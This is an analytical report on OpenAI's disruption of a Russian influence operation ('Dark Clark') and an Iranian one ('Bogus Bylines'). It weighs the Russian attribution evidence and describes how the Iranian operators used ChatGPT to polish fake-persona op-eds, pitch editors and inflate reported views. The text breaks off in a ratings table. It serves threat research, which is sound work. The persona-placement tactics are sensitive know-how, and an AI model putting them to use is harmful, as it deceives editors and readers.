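OpenAI can tell false credit from a claim it cannot verify when an operator asks ChatGPT for recent protests and then lists one of them under "our results", because the messages show where the claim came from. Without such a request, a lack of evidence connecting the operators to a protest does not prove their claim false, since they may have helped to organise it by telephone.

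Press accounts give no figure for how many of the operators' claims were false, which makes the rest of the reports hard to judge. If two in a hundred were false, it would be reasonable to believe most of the others, but if half were, an uncorroborated claim would be about as likely to be false as true. The Peru claim is better supported than most because the forged order shows that somebody ran the hoax. The operators may still have taken credit for somebody else's forgery, most likely another Russian group's, in which case the hoax would still be Russian but not this office's work.

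### The Category 5 rating

Press reports differ on why OpenAI gave Dark Clark its first Category 5 rating. NPR cites the Polish politician's response, while Johnson connects the high ratings for both October operations with fact-checks and official denials. Which reason is right matters because the published account includes several denials but only one Polish politician.

If the politician had said nothing, the articles in Peru and Poland would still support a four, which Nimmo's scale gives to content that mainstream media amplify, though calling Myśl Polska mainstream is generous. A five would then depend on the statements by officials in Ecuador and Bolivia. A minister's denial would justify it if any public response from a prominent person were enough. But Nimmo's wording requires the person to amplify the story, and a denial fits that poorly because the minister was telling people not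 to believe it.

The Polish politician fits Nimmo's wording better than a minister who denies the story does. The politician apparently accepted the story and used it to argue for a policy, which is the kind of help an operation wants from a prominent person. Under the stricter reading, then, the choice between a four and a five depends on one remark by one far-right politician, possibly in answer to a reporter's question.

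The scale is designed to rate the furthest an operation's content spread, so an operation that fails fifty times and wins over one politician can score as high as one that wins over a dozen celebrities. That is useful for spotting an operation whose content has started to spread beyond its own accounts. But it is a bad basis for a headline about the most influential operation OpenAI has ever found, since a five reflects one success and not how often the operators failed.

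Neither the school activity nor the education authority's later warning justifies a rating of six. The activity was part of making the propaganda, so it doesn't count as the story's impact. The forger needed photographs of Peruvian children being taught about Bandera, and the teachers unknowingly helped produce them. The authority's warning was a response to the forgery rather than to the newspaper story. A five is defensible, as long as readers understand how little it took to raise the rating from four.

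### What fact-checks and denials prove

The Peruvian case is a counterexample to Johnson's claim, which is sometimes true, that fact-checks and official denials tend to happen when a story grows so big that the authorities have to respond. The regional director's memo lists a communication from Ukraine's embassy among its sources, and BlackSeaNews reports that an official enquiry from the embassy brought the fraud to light. One complaint from a diplomat could be enough to get a warning sent to every school in the capital, even if nobody else had noticed the story.

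The Bolivian government had a strong reason to deny the water rumour early. It was facing protests, and a rumour about an emergency could cause panic before it reached a million people. The government would presumably let a fake about a pop star spread much further before responding. Whether officials deny a story therefore depends on how dangerous they think it is, as well as on how many people have heard it.

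Fact-checkers may examine a video because it is popular, or because a reader sent it in and it was easy to disprove. The Lupa Media article would be much better evidence that the video spread widely if we also had its view count before the check and some sign that people unconnected to the operation were sharing it, but Johnson reports neither. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI thought some of the fakes had spread far enough to draw a response from fact-checkers and officials. That could happen with a large audience, or with a modest one that happened to include an official willing to respond.

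A denial can also spread the story it is meant to stop. UGEL 06 sent its schools the entire forged order, including the Gmail address, so any head teacher who had not already received it now had a copy. The benefits probably outweighed the risk, because the subject line labelled the document as false and staff could compare the copy with anything in their inbox. But someone forwarding the copy could easily leave out the covering letter.

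Some Russian operations seek this kind of attention. *Escalating the Polish-Ukrainian dispute*, by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes an operation known as Overload, which used AI-generated fakes that impersonated broadcasters such as Euronews and Deutsche Welle. Part of the aim was to "overwhelm" the institutions that analyse disinformation. Even a fact-check that every reader believes is a small success for such an operation, because it takes up a fact-checker's time.

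Operators who write status reports have a further reason to welcome a denial. They can easily attach a government statement about their recording, whereas they would struggle to show a superior that Bolivians had lost trust in their government. This could lead them to favour fakes that officials feel obliged to answer, such as those about threats to the water supply, over quieter propaganda that might persuade more people.

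Staying silent can also do harm. Without the Peruvian authority's warning, schools might have kept sending photographs to the Gmail account, and outsiders would have had far less evidence that the order was forged. But UGEL 06 did not issue the warning until eighteen days after the Myśl Polska story, in a circular to head teachers in Lima that few Polish readers would have seen.

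## How the reports tied campaigns to Russia

NPR said in a summary of its story that the operators' reports provided information about "influence campaigns previously not attributed to Russia", but it didn't list those campaigns. Press accounts of the case describe six activities without mentioning any earlier suspicion of Russian involvement. They also describe two Argentine stunts that others had already linked to Politology.

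| Activity | Public knowledge before October 2026 | Connection to the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order to schools in Lima | Peruvian officials had called it false but named no culprit | The operators' claim and OpenAI's judgement |
| Loyalty pledge in Ecuadorian schools | The education minister had condemned it | OpenAI's judgement, as BlackSeaNews relayed it |
| Video about Ecuadorians recruited to fight Russia | Lupa Media had found the story false | OpenAI's judgement, without published details |
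| Fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador | No earlier attribution in press accounts | Possibly a script written with ChatGPT |
| Fake recording about water cuts in La Paz | The Bolivian government had denied the rumour | Possibly a script written with ChatGPT |
| Social Research Center | It presented itself as an independent research platform | Discussions of wages and staffing, and the Clark persona |
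| Story about President Milei's dog collars | Others had linked it to Politology | The operators' claim of credit |
| Anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires | Others had linked it to Politology | The operators' claim of credit |

Some people may have suspected Russia before OpenAI connected the campaign to a particular group of people there. An order to hang Stepan Bandera's portrait in a classroom suits Russian propaganda so well that Ukraine's embassy in Lima presumably suspected Russians had written it.

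Linking the campaigns to Russia requires showing that the banned accounts belonged to people in Russia and that those people carried out the campaigns. OpenAI has good evidence for the first claim in the language of the chats and the accounts' technical signals. For most of the campaigns, the public evidence for the second claim comes from the operators themselves, who are known to take false credit.

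### What would prove authorship

As with the audio scripts, the best evidence would be a draft from before publication. A ChatGPT conversation from early May that contained the forged Peruvian order's file number would be very strong evidence that the operators' group wrote the order.

Unpublished details would also help, such as the pupil numbers the forger asked schools to report. If an operator told a superior that 140 children took part at one school, and the school's copy of its report gave the same figure, the operator had probably seen that report. A head teacher could confirm the number without access to ChatGPT's records.

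Google may also have records of who opened the Gmail account that received the replies, and from where, though a VPN would disguise the location. Evidence that the operators controlled the account would tie them closely to the hoax, but it wouldn't show whose idea the hoax was, because colleagues can share a password.

An operator who commissioned graffiti might have evidence of it, such as a message telling the painter which wall to use, a receipt, or a photograph taken before any appeared online. The public accounts of Dark Clark mention no such evidence for the graffiti in Buenos Aires.

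### Politology and its leaked files

The two Argentine claims may identify the operators' employer as Politology, which its staff call "the Company", or La Compañía in Spanish. Politology grew out of the influence branch of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force that Yevgeny Prigozhin led until his death in August 2023.

Much of what outsiders know about Politology comes from files leaked to The Continent, a pan-African news outlet, which shared them with other journalists. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* describes 1,431 pages of internal documents covering 2023 and 2024. From these, *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) named more than 60 people who worked for Politology, at least 17 of whom had worked for Prigozhin. The internal accounts recorded spending of more than $7.3 million between January and September 2024.

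Politology was active in Bolivia, one of Dark Clark's main target countries. In July 2024 it sent seven specialists there to help President Luis Arce, whom part of the public accused of staging a coup attempt against himself. They set up a working group inside the communications ministry and bought 40 phones, 20 computers and 80 SIM cards for a new office. The operation failed, and Arce has been in prison on corruption charges since December 2025. A different government was in office by May 2026, when it had to deny the water rumour.

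The journalists found that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken control of Politology. Layan and colleagues saw a document prepared for a December 2023 meeting between the SVR and Politology. In it, someone affiliated with the SVR asked how Politology would spend the money so that it "looks normal" to Russian regulators. Politology asked for an SVR contact to help it open a bank account. On 20 December two companies, Intertechtrade LLC and JSC Inter, signed a contract that the journalists interpret as the start of a hidden funding channel.

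The contract alone would be weak evidence, because the journalists inferred the SVR's role in it. The questions about the money are much stronger evidence. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) adds that the files repeatedly mention the SVR's assistance, and that sources in European intelligence agencies confirmed the takeover. Those sources work for Russia's adversaries, but their account supports what the documents already suggest.

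The leaker may also have had a motive to distort the evidence. INPACT, the research group behind All Eyes on Wagner, later received a second leak, which it used in *Breached* (2026). That leak includes a memo of 24 March 2026 in which Politology's security staff blamed the first leak on Ukrainian, French or American intelligence. If they were right, a hostile service could have chosen the most damaging pages or added false ones.

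But the memo also supports the first leak's authenticity, because its author treated the loss of documents as real. Politology planned to isolate its departments' data from one another and was moving out of an office whose address journalists had published. It would have had little need for these changes if someone had fabricated the files. This argument depends on the second leak being genuine, which INPACT says it verified.

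### The Argentine stories

openDemocracy's *Fake authors, fake stories* describes how Politology's agents spent much of 2024 trying to discredit Javier Milei, Argentina's libertarian president. According to MercoPress (2026), the records show spending of at least $283,100 on media content, at $350 to $3,100 an article, and another $343,000 on intelligence gathering, fieldwork and other costs. One planted story said Milei had sent saboteurs to attack a gas pipeline in Chile.

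Álvarez Jurado (2026) reported that the files list about 250 articles, murals about Milei, and a banner in a stadium. The journalists identified at least four fake bylines on the articles, which is evidence of deception that doesn't depend on Politology's accounts. The payments are harder to confirm. All 15 outlets the journalists interviewed denied taking money from Russian agents.

Editors who took bribes from Russia would have reason to deny it. But some may have taken money from a local middleman who never mentioned Russia, and some of Politology's employees may have invented payments and kept the cash. Álvarez Jurado warns that the results in the files are inflated, and INPACT found that Politology tended to exaggerate its achievements to Moscow. So even when Dark Clark's operators claimed a stunt that Politology also claimed in its files, both reports may be unreliable.

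Lautman writes that Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires and for a fabricated story that Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. She says both already had links to Politology. Álvarez Jurado's article doesn't mention the collars, so that link must have come from another source. The graffiti may be among the murals in the leaked files, but the published accounts don't establish this.

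Press accounts don't give the date of the operators' graffiti claim, which would help a great deal in judging it. Anyone who read Álvarez Jurado's article, published on 2 April 2026, could have claimed Politology's murals afterwards. If the operators had claimed a particular mural in a report the previous winter, and the leaked files later turned out to list the same one, the match would be much harder to put down to chance.

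Politology's presence in Argentina was public even earlier. In June 2025 Milei's spokesman, Manuel Adorni, announced that the intelligence services had identified a network led by two Politology representatives, Lev Andriashvili and his wife, Irina Yakovenko. Argentina's intelligence agency said in April 2026 that it had reported the network to the courts and prosecutors in October 2025, but openDemocracy's *Russia tried to discredit Milei in Argentina* found no trace of such a report. An operator who wanted to take credit for someone else's successes could have read news about Politology for nearly a year before the April article.

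### OpenAI's caution

OpenAI's other clue was that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation, according to Johnson. Without the numbers, it's hard to know how much this means. If they asked twelve questions about Politology and four about the next organisation, the difference might reflect a single afternoon's work.

It is also unclear whether the questions came from insiders. People don't usually ask a chatbot about their own employer, and a new contractor or a jealous competitor would have more reason to ask. But Politology followed its own press coverage, and its March memo analysed the investigations in detail, so an employee monitoring the damage might have asked ChatGPT to summarise every new article.

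The wording of the questions would therefore be better evidence than their number of whether the person asking works at Politology. Someone who asks whether an article has named "our" building probably does, unlike someone who asks who runs Politology. OpenAI has the questions, but Johnson's and Lautman's accounts don't quote any of them.

Lautman reports that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations. The press accounts don't give its detailed reasons, but the two clues are weak enough to explain its uncertainty. One is a claim of credit from people who took credit for things they hadn't done, and the other is an interest in an organisation that had been in the news for months. Neither shows that the operators were paid by Politology, reported to a manager there or had access to its internal files.

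OpenAI and the journalists could look for such evidence by comparing their material. The Dark Clark chats contain wage scales and staffing decisions, and the journalists have Politology's budgets and the biographies of many of its employees. Layan and colleagues also saw documents from December 2025 showing at least 52 people at the St Petersburg headquarters. If the same names, job titles or unusual pay rates appeared in both sets of material, the case would be far stronger.

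### The subscription invoices

By October 2026, INPACT had already connected Politology to ChatGPT. INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two invoices from April and May for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, each costing a little over €20 a month. The billing address was a residential building in central Madrid, but INPACT traced the email addresses to Artur Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic.

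One of the invoices for ChatGPT carried the name David Denis. Denis had worked at the French embassy in Bangui, Central African Republic, and media outlets affiliated with Politology had been attacking him since March. The name therefore connected the subscription to a target of Politology's campaigns. INPACT suggests that Tevosyan may have used it as a joke.

INPACT sent its information to OpenAI, which linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended those accounts. The users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic, and done open-source research. Anthropic said it was investigating the Claude account.

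Lautman discusses the invoices, the leaked files and Dark Clark together, but says INPACT's investigation did not establish whether Tevosyan's accounts were connected to Dark Clark. She also writes that Politology had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude, but the invoices support only the claim that a Politology coordinator had subscriptions. He might have paid for them himself or claimed the money back from head office.

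The invoices make it slightly more likely that Politology's Latin American staff also used ChatGPT, but a billion people use AI and many of them write reports for work. OpenAI could also have checked whether the two groups of accounts shared payment cards, devices or pasted documents, but the press accounts mention no such match. This is only weak evidence against a common employer, because colleagues in Bangui and on a Latin American project might have had no reason to share any of these.

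Politology's rules on AI raise another difficulty. The March and May 2026 memos that INPACT obtained require staff to remove names and other sensitive details from anything they enter into a language model. Staff may use temporary sessions for sensitive queries, but may not enter confidential data even there. Politology also decided to run models on its own hardware. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to discuss wages, dismissals and the management of a secret front organisation, which is roughly what those rules were meant to prevent.

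The ban on entering confidential data is weak evidence against a connection because employees may not have followed it. Tevosyan had a ChatGPT subscription in April and May, while Politology was still writing the memos, and some of Dark Clark's chats may be older than the rules. If anything, the ban suggests that managers thought employees were likely to enter confidential data.

### Who the operators might have been

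The simplest explanation is that Dark Clark was one of Politology's projects. Both worked in Argentina and Bolivia, tried to place stories in outlets they didn't own, and imitated official web addresses. Politology copied the website of the Lobito Corridor, an African railway project, at an address with one letter missing, and the Peruvian forger put the education authority's address in the name of a Gmail account.

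INPACT's October investigation added another similarity, an interest in India. Politology had expanded its targets to Europe, the Middle East and India, according to the investigation, and the Social Research Center said it studied India's relations with Latin America. The investigation came out nineteen days after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI may not have known about Politology's expansion when it decided how strong a conclusion to draw. However, the center may have chosen India only because the subject was harmless, and other Russian groups also have reasons to be interested in so large a country.

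Politology's reorganisation could explain some of the questions about Politology. After its departments stopped sharing information, employees may have found it easier to learn about other departments from the press than from colleagues.

Alternatively, the operators may have worked for a contractor or a rival. *The Kremlin's New Contractors* (Shekhovtsov, 2025) describes a Russian market for political warfare in which initiatives from below have operated alongside state media and intelligence services. Politology itself bought services from outsiders. Its financial records include an order for fake Facebook profiles and $3,400 for graffiti and a demonstration in Angola in September 2024 against President Joe Biden's visit.

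A contractor could have planted the dog-collar story for Politology and then truthfully reported it to their own boss. Both the operators' claim and the earlier link to Politology would then be correct. Former employees could also have taken their knowledge and their list of past achievements to a new employer.

A rival would have reason to study Politology closely and take credit for its successes. This would be risky if both depended on the SVR, because an officer who oversaw Politology would probably know who had paid for the graffiti. It would work better on a client who had no access to Politology's reports. OpenAI could not identify the superior, so the size of the risk is unknown.

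Finally, the operators may have had no connection to Politology. If they were looking for real incidents to pass off as their own, as BlackSeaNews reported, a search in Argentina would soon have led them to Politology. They might then have asked more questions about it and claimed a couple of its stunts. This one practice would explain both of OpenAI's clues. The operators could still have run the think tank and the school hoaxes themselves and taken false credit only for the Argentine successes.

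A common organisation, or a contractor working for it, still seems somewhat more likely than the alternatives, mainly because Politology is the only Russian organisation that the leaked files place in both Argentina and Bolivia, with the money and staff for this kind of work. The dog collars and the queries add little, because unconnected operators taking false credit would have left the same clues. The evidence about Politology may also partly reflect whose files happened to leak, since a competitor with better security could have worked in both countries without anyone writing about it.

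### Russia, Politology and the SVR

The attribution to Russia is the firmest of OpenAI's conclusions. The operators discussed salaries and staff in private text that outsiders were not supposed to read, and it would be strange for someone imitating a Russian operator to embarrass the country to keep pretending there. The use of Russian alone is weaker evidence, because many people outside Russia speak it.

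Some coverage went beyond OpenAI's conclusions and said that Politology had conducted the campaign. BlackSeaNews attributed this claim to the researchers. Dark Clark is OpenAI's name for a group of accounts and their users' activity, not for an organisation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) similarly calls those Anthropic observes abusing AI "Generative Threat Groups", an internal designation that lets the company discuss a case before it knows an employer's name.

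Others blamed Russian intelligence, though OpenAI had named no agency. The summary of Дубровский's article for Radio Svoboda, *"Темная Кларк" Кремля. Как ИИ помогает России влиять на Западное полушарие*, attributed the invention of Clark to Russia's "special services".

The published evidence connects Dark Clark to the SVR only through Politology, so the connection is less certain than either of its two links. For illustration, if there is a 60% chance that Politology ran Dark Clark, and a 90% chance that the SVR controlled Politology if it did, the chance that both are true is 54%. Even strong evidence that the SVR controlled Politology can therefore leave the SVR's role in Dark Clark uncertain. The SVR could also have run Dark Clark through another organisation, but nobody has published evidence of that.

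The leaked files support the view that the SVR financed Politology and influenced its priorities, but the SVR did not necessarily order each campaign. An SVR officer might have approved a budget for Argentina without knowing that it would fund content about the president's dogs.

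## The Iranian operation's reports, articles and comments

The operators in the Iranian case, Bogus Bylines, also used ChatGPT to write internal reports, but OpenAI relied on those reports much less than in the Russian case. The Iranian operators prepared their articles and comments in ChatGPT, so OpenAI could see the work in progress and then find it published online.

### From draft to byline

The operators wrote their prompts in Persian and pasted in draft articles in English. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes how they asked ChatGPT to assess a draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines, approved the revisions it suggested, and then asked for a covering email to the editor. Opinion editors get plenty of pitches that ignore the word limit, so an article that followed the rules probably had an advantage before anyone considered its argument.

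The articles appeared under seven names: Ericka Feusier, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ervin B. Hoskins, Alice Johnson, Noah Lamington and Jenny Williams. Most were supposedly American, though Lamington's biography gave New Zealand as home. The operators had ChatGPT write Harrison's biography, and they set up accounts in that name on Medium, X and Facebook. As Mina points out, an editor who searched for a persona might find earlier articles, a biography and several matching profiles. Each published article made the next one easier to place.

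A more careful search might have exposed some of them. The location information on Hoskins's X and Instagram accounts contradicted the biography, and Meta removed the Instagram account in August. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign. But the name is common, so an editor who knew about that case might reasonably have assumed this was someone else.

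OpenAI found almost 100 articles, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. They became more frequent in March 2026, after the US-Iran war began. Overall, the operation averaged six or seven articles a month, or about one per persona, which a single fluent writer could manage without AI. OpenAI's count includes syndicated articles, so it may include several copies of the same text.

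i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), relaying reporting by The Washington Post, describes the articles' arguments as often nuanced and not uniformly anti-Israel. Lamington wrote about the dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox Israelis into the army. Hoskins criticised Itamar Ben Gvir, a far-right Israeli minister whom France had barred from entering, but also expressed support for Israel's security. Another article questioned whether Jared Kushner's business ties in the Gulf had influenced American policy towards Iran, a question many sincere commentators have also asked.

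The Jerusalem Post's *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media* (2026) has a slightly misleading headline. Most of the articles that journalists have described were opinion pieces, and Mina notes that an article could make a legitimate criticism while hiding who commissioned it.

Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, two months before the latest article appeared. An editor may have taken that long to publish a submission, or a website may have reprinted an old article. The operators may also have continued with another AI tool or without one.

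### The comments

The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which they often posted minutes apart. The comments cast Iran as a victim standing up to an aggressive United States, and Israel as an unreliable ally. A smaller number were about American domestic politics, and some promoted the operation's articles.

The operators particularly targeted Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in Britain that criticizes the Iranian government. They produced more than two dozen batches of hostile Persian replies to its posts. An English-language article under the Gonzalez name, which ran in LA Progressive and CounterPunch for left-wing American readers, accused the broadcaster of helping to create the impression that Iranians had welcomed the attacks on their country.

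Hardly anyone responded to the comments. Most got a few likes, according to Iran Journal, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts.

### What the internal reports counted

In press accounts, OpenAI's main finding about the Iranian reports is that they used a misleading statistic. Iran Journal explains that the operators had ChatGPT prepare figures for the reports and measured success by the views of the posts they had commented under, rather than the views of the comments themselves.

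Suppose Iran International posts a video that 300,000 people watch, and 40 of them read an operator's reply. Under this method, the operator could report 300,000 views. The operators could also improve their results by replying to more popular posts. If they applied the method to their replies to Iran International, their campaign against the broadcaster would have looked more successful whenever its audience grew.

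The press accounts don't explain how OpenAI checked the figures, but these claims are much easier to check than the Russian claims about Peru because nobody has to work out who caused an event. OpenAI could see from the chats what the operators were counting, and it could look up the comments to see how people had reacted. It found relatively few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk.

The figures may have been accurate, since the posts presumably had that many views. A superior who opened one to check would have seen the reported number and might have been reassured. The superior would have had to scroll down to the operation's comment to see that it had two likes.

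The Jerusalem Post quotes OpenAI as saying both campaigns used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their effectiveness. The only Iranian example in the coverage is the view counts. There is no public evidence that the Iranians took false credit for events, as the Russians did. The coverage also leaves out who received the reports, how many there were and whether they included figures for the articles. The articles were the operation's main success, so it would be useful to know whether the operators exaggerated the articles' reach too.

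### Which articles got past an editor

OpenAI did not name the outlets, but journalists have since named at least eleven, close to the dozen or so that OpenAI counted.

The best-documented case is the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida that ran a Hoskins column about the war. Mina, citing The Washington Post, reports that the publisher, David Adlerstein, received the column from PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper with material for years. Adlerstein found it thoughtful and suitable for the paper's readers. Because he trusted PeaceVoice, he did not check who Hoskins was. The column clearly got past an editor, and the case shows how an operation can benefit from trust between two other parties. If PeaceVoice also sent the column to other newspapers, the operators needed to deceive only one organisation to reach them all.

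NBC News counted at least 21 articles under four of the bylines on the British site Middle East Monitor, probably about a fifth of the total. In a later statement, the site referred to procedures for opinion submissions, so somebody there presumably read the articles before accepting them. But an editor who had already published Hoskins five times may not have read the sixth article very closely, so the 21 articles are weaker evidence of the operators' skill than acceptances by 21 different editors would be.

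Daily Kos, a progressive American site, is different because the Hoskins persona posted in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear. The operators did not own Daily Kos, X or Medium, but posting on any of them required little more than an account, so the Daily Kos posts should not count as articles accepted by an editor. They may still have helped the operation, since a reader who followed a link might see the Daily Kos name and miss the disclaimer.

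| Outlet | What appeared there | Did an editor choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Port St. Joe Star | A Hoskins column about the war | Yes |
| Middle East Monitor | At least 21 articles under four bylines | Very probably |
| International Policy Digest | A Lamington article about Netanyahu's government | Probably, but the coverage doesn't describe any review |
| Modern Diplomacy | A Hoskins article about Ben Gvir | As above |
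| LA Progressive and CounterPunch | A Gonzalez article about Netanyahu, Trump and Iran International | As above |
| News Register | A Gonzalez article about diplomacy and war | As above |
| Eurasia Review, Common Dreams and IA Forum | Feusier articles, including some about Iraq and American unemployment | As above |
| Daily Kos community section | Posts by the Hoskins persona | No |

It is unclear whether OpenAI included the Daily Kos posts in its count of almost 100 articles. If it did, editors approved fewer than that. They approved fewer still if some sites automatically reprinted syndicated articles.

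### How the outlets responded

Middle East Monitor did not reply to NPR, but it had taken down the fake authors' pages by the time NPR published its story on 8 October. It later said it had removed the articles identified as AI-generated and was reviewing how it handled opinion submissions, according to i24NEWS. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception and tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

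Daily Kos told NPR that its community section was separate from its staff's reporting. The section's rules forbid "Pretending to be someone you're not", but the Hoskins posts were still up when NPR published its story.

The main problem was the false identities, but Middle East Monitor and PeaceVoice both concentrated on AI. A rule against AI-generated text would not stop an operator who wrote good English from submitting a column under a false name, and it could exclude a real writer in Baghdad who used ChatGPT to correct the grammar. A short video call with each new contributor would address the deception more directly, though a determined operation could hire somebody to appear on camera. An outlet with two or three staff might also find a call too much work for an unpaid opinion piece.

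### Followers and readers

One outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook in August 2026, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, according to The Jerusalem Post. The outlet was probably Middle East Monitor, since i24NEWS gives almost the same Facebook figure for that site.

A subheading in The Jerusalem Post said that outlets had shared the articles "to millions of social media followers". The three figures add up to about 2.9 million, but many people probably follow the outlet on more than one platform. Facebook also doesn't show every post to every follower, and the outlets promoted only some of the articles. An article can therefore have far fewer readers than an outlet has followers. As a hypothetical example, if a post appeared in the feeds of 3% of the 2 million Facebook followers and 1% of those people opened the link, the article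 would gain 600 readers.

Johnson reports that OpenAI found the articles often drew few comments and little response on social media. This probably understates their readership, because most people who read an opinion piece don't comment on it. The outlets' page-view records would be far better evidence, but the press accounts don't include any.

Someone can follow Middle East Monitor for years without ever seeing a Hoskins column, so it would be a mistake to count the outlet's followers as the articles' readers. The operators made the same mistake in their internal reports when they counted everyone who saw a post as having seen the comment below it.

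A small paper could be more useful to the operation than its circulation suggests. Subscribers to a weekly paper in Florida are likely to have mixed views about the war, while readers of a progressive or anti-war site may already have agreed with much of what Hoskins wrote.

### One operation with two ratings

OpenAI rated the articles a four on the Breakout Scale and the comments a two. The same operation produced both, about the same war and with the same AI tool, so differences in money or writing skill are less likely to explain the gap than they would be between two separate operations.

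However, part of the difference comes from how the scale works. An article in a mainstream outlet can rate a four even if fifty people read it, because it is already outside social media, while a comment that 100,000 people saw could remain a two if it stayed on one platform. The ratings are therefore a more reliable measure of where the material appeared than of how many people saw it.

Some separate evidence also suggests that the articles did better than the comments. Several outlets promoted the articles to their followers, whereas the comments got few likes, many of them from the operators. The articles also lasted longer. A reader could find a Hoskins column through a search engine months later, and another website could reprint it, but a reply to a news post is usually buried within a day. OpenAI sees the same advantage for real media outlets across the 30 operations it has exposed.

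The articles also took more work, since each needed a draft, revisions, a pitch and an editor's agreement, while ChatGPT could produce a batch of comments in seconds. Without knowing how many hours the operators spent on each method, it is impossible to say which reached more readers per hour. It seems unlikely that the comments did, given how few people appear to have noticed them.

Many of the outlets that ran the articles were specialist or activist websites, which only loosely fit the fourth category's description, "mainstream media". The Port St. Joe Star, an ordinary local newspaper, fits it better, though its audience is much smaller than Middle East Monitor's.

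### A campaign for hire?

OpenAI described the activity as "consistent with" a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but the press accounts include little of its reasoning. Iran Journal reports only that the activity generally resembled the way such firms work.

OpenAI had more specific evidence in an earlier case, the Russian operation Stop News. OpenAI (2025) reported that the operation's users had also generated promotional material for what looked like a range of Russian companies, including advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. A government propaganda office would have little reason to advertise gambling, so the mixture suggested that the operator was a marketing firm with several clients. None of the coverage of Bogus Bylines mentions unrelated commercial work.

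Other features of the operation fit a commercial firm. It offered both articles and comments, as a marketing agency might, and its view counts resemble the figures that agencies send to clients. A firm would also have a strong motive to inflate those counts, since a pleased client might renew the contract. But state employees have budgets to defend and could inflate the counts too. The phrase "consistent with" leaves open the possibility that the operators worked directly for the Iranian state.

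If the operators did work for a firm, the Iranian government is an obvious candidate for the client because the comments took the government's side in a war, but a state-linked foundation or a wealthy supporter could also have hired the firm. The Jerusalem Post began its story by saying that Iran had used AI in the operation, but OpenAI concluded only that the accounts originated in Iran.

A contract, a payment record or a message containing a client's corrections would be strong evidence. The Michael Harrison persona may also offer a lead. If Meta had traced the March campaign to a company, and that campaign used the same persona, investigators would have good reason to suspect that company of running Bogus Bylines. Iran Journal doesn't say whom Meta held responsible.

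### How much AI helped

Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI was valuable to the Iranian operators "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it helped them produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said an Iranian operation like this would have struggled a lot more a few years ago.

In OpenAI's view, both October operations used an older method that AI had made somewhat easier. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI compared the fake Iranian journalists to "Alice Donovan", an invented journalist from a Russian influence campaign in 2017, before ChatGPT existed.

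These views are mostly compatible. The Donovan case shows that an operation can invent a journalist without a chatbot, but it doesn't show that this group in Iran could have done so. Linvill was talking about the quality of the Iranians' English, while OpenAI was describing the overall method of two very different operations. The Jerusalem Post also reports OpenAI's view that AI made malicious actors more fluent and gave them greater editorial ability, which is close to Linvill's point.

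OpenAI could narrow the remaining disagreement by comparing the drafts the operators pasted in with ChatGPT's revisions. If the drafts were already fluent, ChatGPT probably saved the operators a few hours of editing, though they could have written those drafts with another AI tool. If the drafts were so poor that an editor would have stopped reading after the first paragraph, Linvill is right that ChatGPT made a large difference. Linvill had no access to the chats, and the coverage doesn't quote any drafts.

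AI seems to have mattered more for the articles' quality than for their quantity, since the group produced only six or seven a month when it could have generated hundreds in an afternoon. The operators presumably held back because each article still needed an outlet willing to take it, and a freelancer who sent an editor ten columns a week would look strange.

OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo had made a similar argument two years earlier, saying that AI could increase the volume of an operation's content and improve its translations but didn't solve the harder problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The Iranian comments support this, since the operators could generate as many as they liked but still had almost no audience.

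The articles are a partial exception. ChatGPT helped the operators follow an outlet's guidelines and write to its editor, so it helped with distribution as well as writing. But it could not give them the outlet's readers or make Adlerstein trust PeaceVoice. A competent editor with good English could have given the operators the same help, so ChatGPT probably helped most if they had no such person on staff.

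## Whether planted stories reach further than fake accounts

The gap between the Iranian articles and the Iranian comments fits a pattern that OpenAI sees in its other cases. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found that, among all 30 operations it has exposed, those whose stories appear in genuine news outlets usually get further than those that depend on fake accounts. NPR describes a narrower comparison, in which OpenAI looked at the campaigns that the banned accounts had mentioned and found that those aimed at established outlets "appeared to have reached a wider audience". Neither account gives the number of operations in each group, and the pattern would be much more convincing if it held for ten placement campaigns than if it held for two.

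### The ratings so far

OpenAI has published enough ratings to rebuild much of the comparison. The first appeared in its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which put none of the five operations it covered above category two. The Atlas News (2024) adds that one of them, the Chinese network Spamouflage, got a two. OpenAI rated six more in June 2025, then added another and lowered an old rating in October 2025. For June 2026, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had given one campaign a one and another a two. OpenAI gave the one to Tech and Tariffs, so the two must belong to Data Center Bandwagon.

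| Operation | Reported | Origin | Main channel | Breakout Scale rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | May 2024 | Russia | Telegram | 2 or lower |
| Doppelganger | May 2024 | Russia | X, 9GAG and its own websites | 2 or lower |
| Spamouflage | May 2024 | China | X, Medium and Blogspot | 2 |
| IUVM | May 2024 | Iran | Its own website | 2 or lower |
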